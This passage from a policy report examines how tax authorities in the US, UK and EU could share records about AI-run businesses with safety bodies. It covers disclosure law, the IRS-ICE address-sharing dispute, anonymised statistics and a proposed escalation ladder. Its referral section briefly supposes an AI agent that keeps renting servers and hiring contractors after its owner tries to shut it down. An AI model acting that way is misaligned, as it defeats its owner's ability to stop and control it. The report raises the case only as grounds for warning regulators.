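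Most of the ways a federal safety body might obtain named records involve crime. The head of any federal agency can request certain records for a criminal investigation, and the IRS can alert an agency to a possible federal crime without being asked. Apart from a taxpayer's identity, neither route covers what taxpayers file about themselves. For example, the IRS could pass on what a supplier told an auditor about a shop, but not the shop's own payroll return. Most signs of an AI-run business come from its own filings, and running a shop with agents isn't a crime. The IRS can also warn law enforcement of an imminent danger of death or injury, and it can use the taxpayer's own filings to do so.

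British law starts from a similar ban. Under section 18 of the *Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005*, HMRC officials may disclose information only for HMRC's own functions, with the taxpayer's consent, or under a court order or another listed exception. HMRC tells its staff that helping with wider government aims doesn't count as one of its functions. According to HMRC, even confirming something that another body already knows is a disclosure, so the AI Security Institute couldn't send HMRC a list of suspected AI-run businesses and ask which had no employees. An official who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to two years in prison.

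HMRC can also disclose data under a public-interest exception, which its *Public Interest Disclosures* calls "narrowly drawn and very specific". HMRC's commissioners must authorise the disclosure and believe that it is in the public interest, and it must be of a kind listed in law, such as intelligence for the police. The Treasury can add to the list by regulation. Parliament can also pass a separate law, called a statutory gateway, to allow disclosure to a particular recipient.

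In the EU, national tax secrecy laws apply alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects information about people, including sole traders, but not about companies themselves. A tax authority generally needs a legal basis to use records it collected from a sole trader for tax for an unrelated purpose. Under the GDPR, statistical work counts as compatible with the original purpose if the authority applies safeguards.

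EU rules on tax cooperation also limit the use of records from other member states. If Ireland sends Finland a report on a Finnish seller's takings, Finland can use it for tax but needs Ireland's permission for most other purposes. Member states may use country-by-country reports only to assess tax risks and for economic or statistical analysis.

| Place | Named records for an AI safety body | Anonymous totals | What would allow wider access |
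|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only under narrow exceptions, mostly for federal crimes | Yes | An act of Congress |
| United Kingdom | Only under a listed exception | Yes | Treasury regulations or a statutory gateway |
| European Union | Generally no | Yes | National law, plus the sending country's permission for exchanged records |

### The American dispute over immigration enforcement

In 2025, the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289. In 90% of those cases, the IRS had matched a name and tax number without checking the address that ICE supplied.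 ICE's address field needed only a five- or nine-digit number where the postcode would go, and some entries read "Unknown Address". A single ICE employee received all the records.

Under Section 6103, a request for tax information must include the taxpayer's address, and the IRS may disclose the information only to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case. In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington found that the IRS's agreement to share taxpayer information with immigration authorities was probably lawful, because the IRS may disclose addresses for criminal investigations if it receives a valid request. But on 8 September, the court upheld an order blocking the procedure that the IRS had used. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the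 procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

In a separate case, a Massachusetts judge barred ICE in February from using the addresses it already had. At an October hearing on the government's appeal, judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No ruling had been reported by early December. ICE has said it did not use the data to deport people, according to Brookings.

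A similar dispute could easily arise over AI-run businesses. Congress wrote the exception for individual investigations, and two agencies used it to process more than a million requests at once. ICE already had the addresses by the time a court first intervened, in November 2025. A tax authority that kept a list of 10,395 flagged businesses could expect other agencies to ask for it, and some might not care that only 400 of those businesses were AI-run.

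### What happened to tax filing

Some evidence suggests that the agreement discouraged immigrants from filing, but nobody has measured the national effect. Many immigrants who can't get a Social Security number file with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN). At one Massachusetts nonprofit, filings by ITIN holders fell by 25% in 2025, to just over 100, and applications for new ITINs fell to 35, a quarter of the previous year's number, according to Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026) describes a Maryland tax firm that had lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15% of the total, by April 2026.

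These declines may have other causes. The Maryland firm's owner said some clients had left the region or the country, willingly or not. Since the 2025 tax year, a parent has also needed a Social Security number to claim the child tax credit, so some families have less to gain by filing. That change came too late to explain the Massachusetts decline, but the general rise in immigration arrests might explain it.

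Official counts don't settle the question. The IRS had about 5 million active ITINs in October 2025, according to *Assessment of the IRS’s Individual Taxpayer Identification Number Program* (2026) by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax inspectorate. But an ITIN expires only after three tax years without use, so someone who filed in spring 2024 and then stopped would still have an active number until the end of 2027. The Yale Budget Lab's 2025 estimate of $313 billion in lost revenue over ten years is a forecast, with a range of $147 billion to $479 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Could Lose Billions in Revenue Due to Fewer Unauthorized Immigrants*.

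The Inquirer reports that some accountants have helped immigrant entrepreneurs file through limited liability companies. Anyone watching company registrations for signs of AI would see these companies as new businesses.

### Ways to share the data

Publishing totals is the safest option, as long as nobody can work out one business's figures from them. Statistical agencies usually require a minimum number of businesses behind each published figure. Suppose the minimum is ten, and an agency reports that 12 AI-run bookshops had combined sales of €10 million. If one shop made €9 million of those sales, the total comes close to revealing its figure, so the agency also needs a rule against publishing totals that one business dominates. It must also check whether subtracting one total from another would reveal a single business's sales. If it publishes one total for a region's 40 bookshops and another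 for the 39 outside a particular village, the difference is the village shop's sales.

Requiring at least ten AI-run businesses per cell would hide most of the early evidence. In the earlier example, 500 AI-run businesses spread over 80 sectors would average about six per sector. The agency could instead count all the businesses in a sector toward the minimum, about 12,500 on average, and publish only the estimated share that agents run. Publishing an estimate of 0.05% wouldn't identify any of the six, although publishing their combined sales might. Once agents ran 1% of the businesses in an average sector, or about 125, the agency could usually publish their sales or value added as well.

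Researchers who need individual records can work inside a statistical agency's secure system, where they see records without names and staff check the results before release. HMRC's Datalab is one such facility. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that the IRS can share tax records with the US Census Bureau only for censuses and related statistical work, so a safety body's project would have to fit that purpose. The Census Bureau would still be a better host than the BEA, which can receive only corporations' records and would miss every sole trader.

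Removing names from tax records doesn't disguise a well-known business. Anyone who had read about Andon Market could probably recognise a San Francisco gift shop with three employees and heavy losses. Staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation have argued that tax data shouldn't go to a recipient that can't use or doesn't need them. By that standard, a safety body that wants to know how fast agents are spreading usually shouldn't get the records, because the published estimate is enough.

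The recipient of a warning would need named records for an individual case that looked dangerous. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's agent is still renting servers and hiring contractors after the owner tried to shut it down. The law should let the tax authority report this, but only after a named official has read the case and explained in writing what the danger is and why the recipient needs the records. A high score from the detection system shouldn't be enough, since most flagged businesses are run by humans.

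Britain's Parliament could adapt an existing clause that lets HMRC share information with the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain. In the text that Better Regulation reproduces, the recipient may not use the information for another purpose or pass it on without HMRC's consent. Breaking that rule can be a crime if the information identifies someone. The clause doesn't require a written reason for each case, so Parliament would need to add that requirement.

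### A proposed response ladder

These steps are a proposal, and no government is known to use them. They start with the least intrusive response, and each step has someone responsible for it.

| Step | When to take it | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the estimate | Every quarter | Statistical agency | Release the AI-run share of each sector with its margin of error |
| Sample more | A sector reaches 1% of value added and has at least doubled in a year | Tax authority's analysts | Question more randomly chosen businesses in that sector |
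| Ask questions | The larger sample confirms the rise | Tax authority's compliance staff | Ask high-scoring businesses who makes their decisions and who can stop the agents |
| Audit | Records or answers suggest unpaid tax | Tax auditors | Carry out an ordinary tax audit |
| Refer | A case meets the legal test | A senior tax official, then the safety body or police | Send only the records that the case requires |

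For many warnings, publication would be the most important step. A finance ministry could use the estimate to plan for lower payroll tax revenue, and a safety body could test the agents that businesses in the affected sector commonly use.

A larger sample would show whether the rise is real. In the example of a million businesses, questioning 4,000 of the flagged ones instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error from about 120 AI-run businesses to about 50. At half a day each, the extra 3,000 inquiries would take seven or eight officials a year, so the authority should do this only in sectors where the estimate has changed.

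The authority should keep answers from the random samples out of its audit files. An owner who expects an honest answer to lead to an audit has a reason to lie, and false answers would spoil the estimate. Officials may, however, act on answers from high-scoring businesses, and the authority should tell those owners so in its letter.

The tax authority should audit a business only if it has a tax reason. If AI agents make all of a gift shop's decisions but the shop has paid what it owes, the authority has nothing to collect and should close the case. A senior official could consider a referral without an audit, for example as soon as an owner replies that nobody can stop the agents.

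### Whether tax officials have the mandate and skill

Critics could reasonably object that revenue officials know how to check a VAT return but not how to judge an AI system's autonomy. The objection is strongest at the last step of the ladder, because a tax auditor can't tell whether an agent that ignored an instruction is dangerous or merely badly configured. The safety body should make that judgment.

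The earlier steps require less expertise. Officials would ask who makes the main decisions, and a safety body could write the questions and help with difficult answers. Tax authorities already do work that has little to do with tax. HMRC enforces the minimum wage and, according to its *Information disclosure gateways with other government departments*, supervises some businesses under the money-laundering rules.

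In the United States, section 6103 defines tax administration to include gathering statistics and developing tax policy. That probably covers estimating how much of the tax base depends on AI-run businesses. The IRS would need new authority from Congress to investigate a business only because agents run it, since that probably falls outside the definition.

Staffing is a more serious problem than skill. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns in the 2026 filing season despite a 27% cut to its workforce (Bramwell, 2026, *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*). Short-staffed agencies tend to neglect optional work first. TIGTA found that since September 2019 the IRS had not completed any on-site reviews of the agents who check ITIN applicants' documents. The IRS said that it lacked resources and that the reviews weren't mandatory. It could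 easily neglect random inquiries about AI too, unless they had their own budget.

### Whether monitoring would drive businesses away

A warning system could also make its own data less complete. If owners of AI-run businesses feared scrutiny, they might stop filing, move abroad or take payment in ways that nobody reports. The Tax Policy Center's *The New ICE-IRS Data Sharing Agreement Has Three Problems* similarly argues that some immigrants may move to informal jobs where employers don't withhold tax.

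The comparison with immigrants probably exaggerates the danger that owners will leave the tax system. An immigrant who files a return may risk deportation, while the owner of a lawful AI-run shop would risk a letter and perhaps an audit. The owner would also lose a lot by leaving, including VAT credits and many business customers. Owners who are hiding something else are the most likely to leave, and they may be the ones a safety body most wants to find. To find them, officials would have to rely on other companies' records.

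A promise of confidentiality would not reassure everyone. ITIN holders had such assurances for years before the 2025 agreement, according to Brookings. Lawmakers could write the limits into law before the system starts, including a ban on bulk transfers and a date for deleting individual scores. A later legislature could still repeal them, but an agency couldn't lawfully change them by signing an agreement.

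The authority could also measure whether its questions drive businesses away, because it would choose the first 1,000 at random from the 10,395 flagged. If 8% of those stopped filing within a year, but only 5% of the flagged businesses it hadn't contacted did, the questions would be the likely cause. Only about 38 of the 1,000 would be AI-run, though, so the comparison would mostly show how human-run businesses react.
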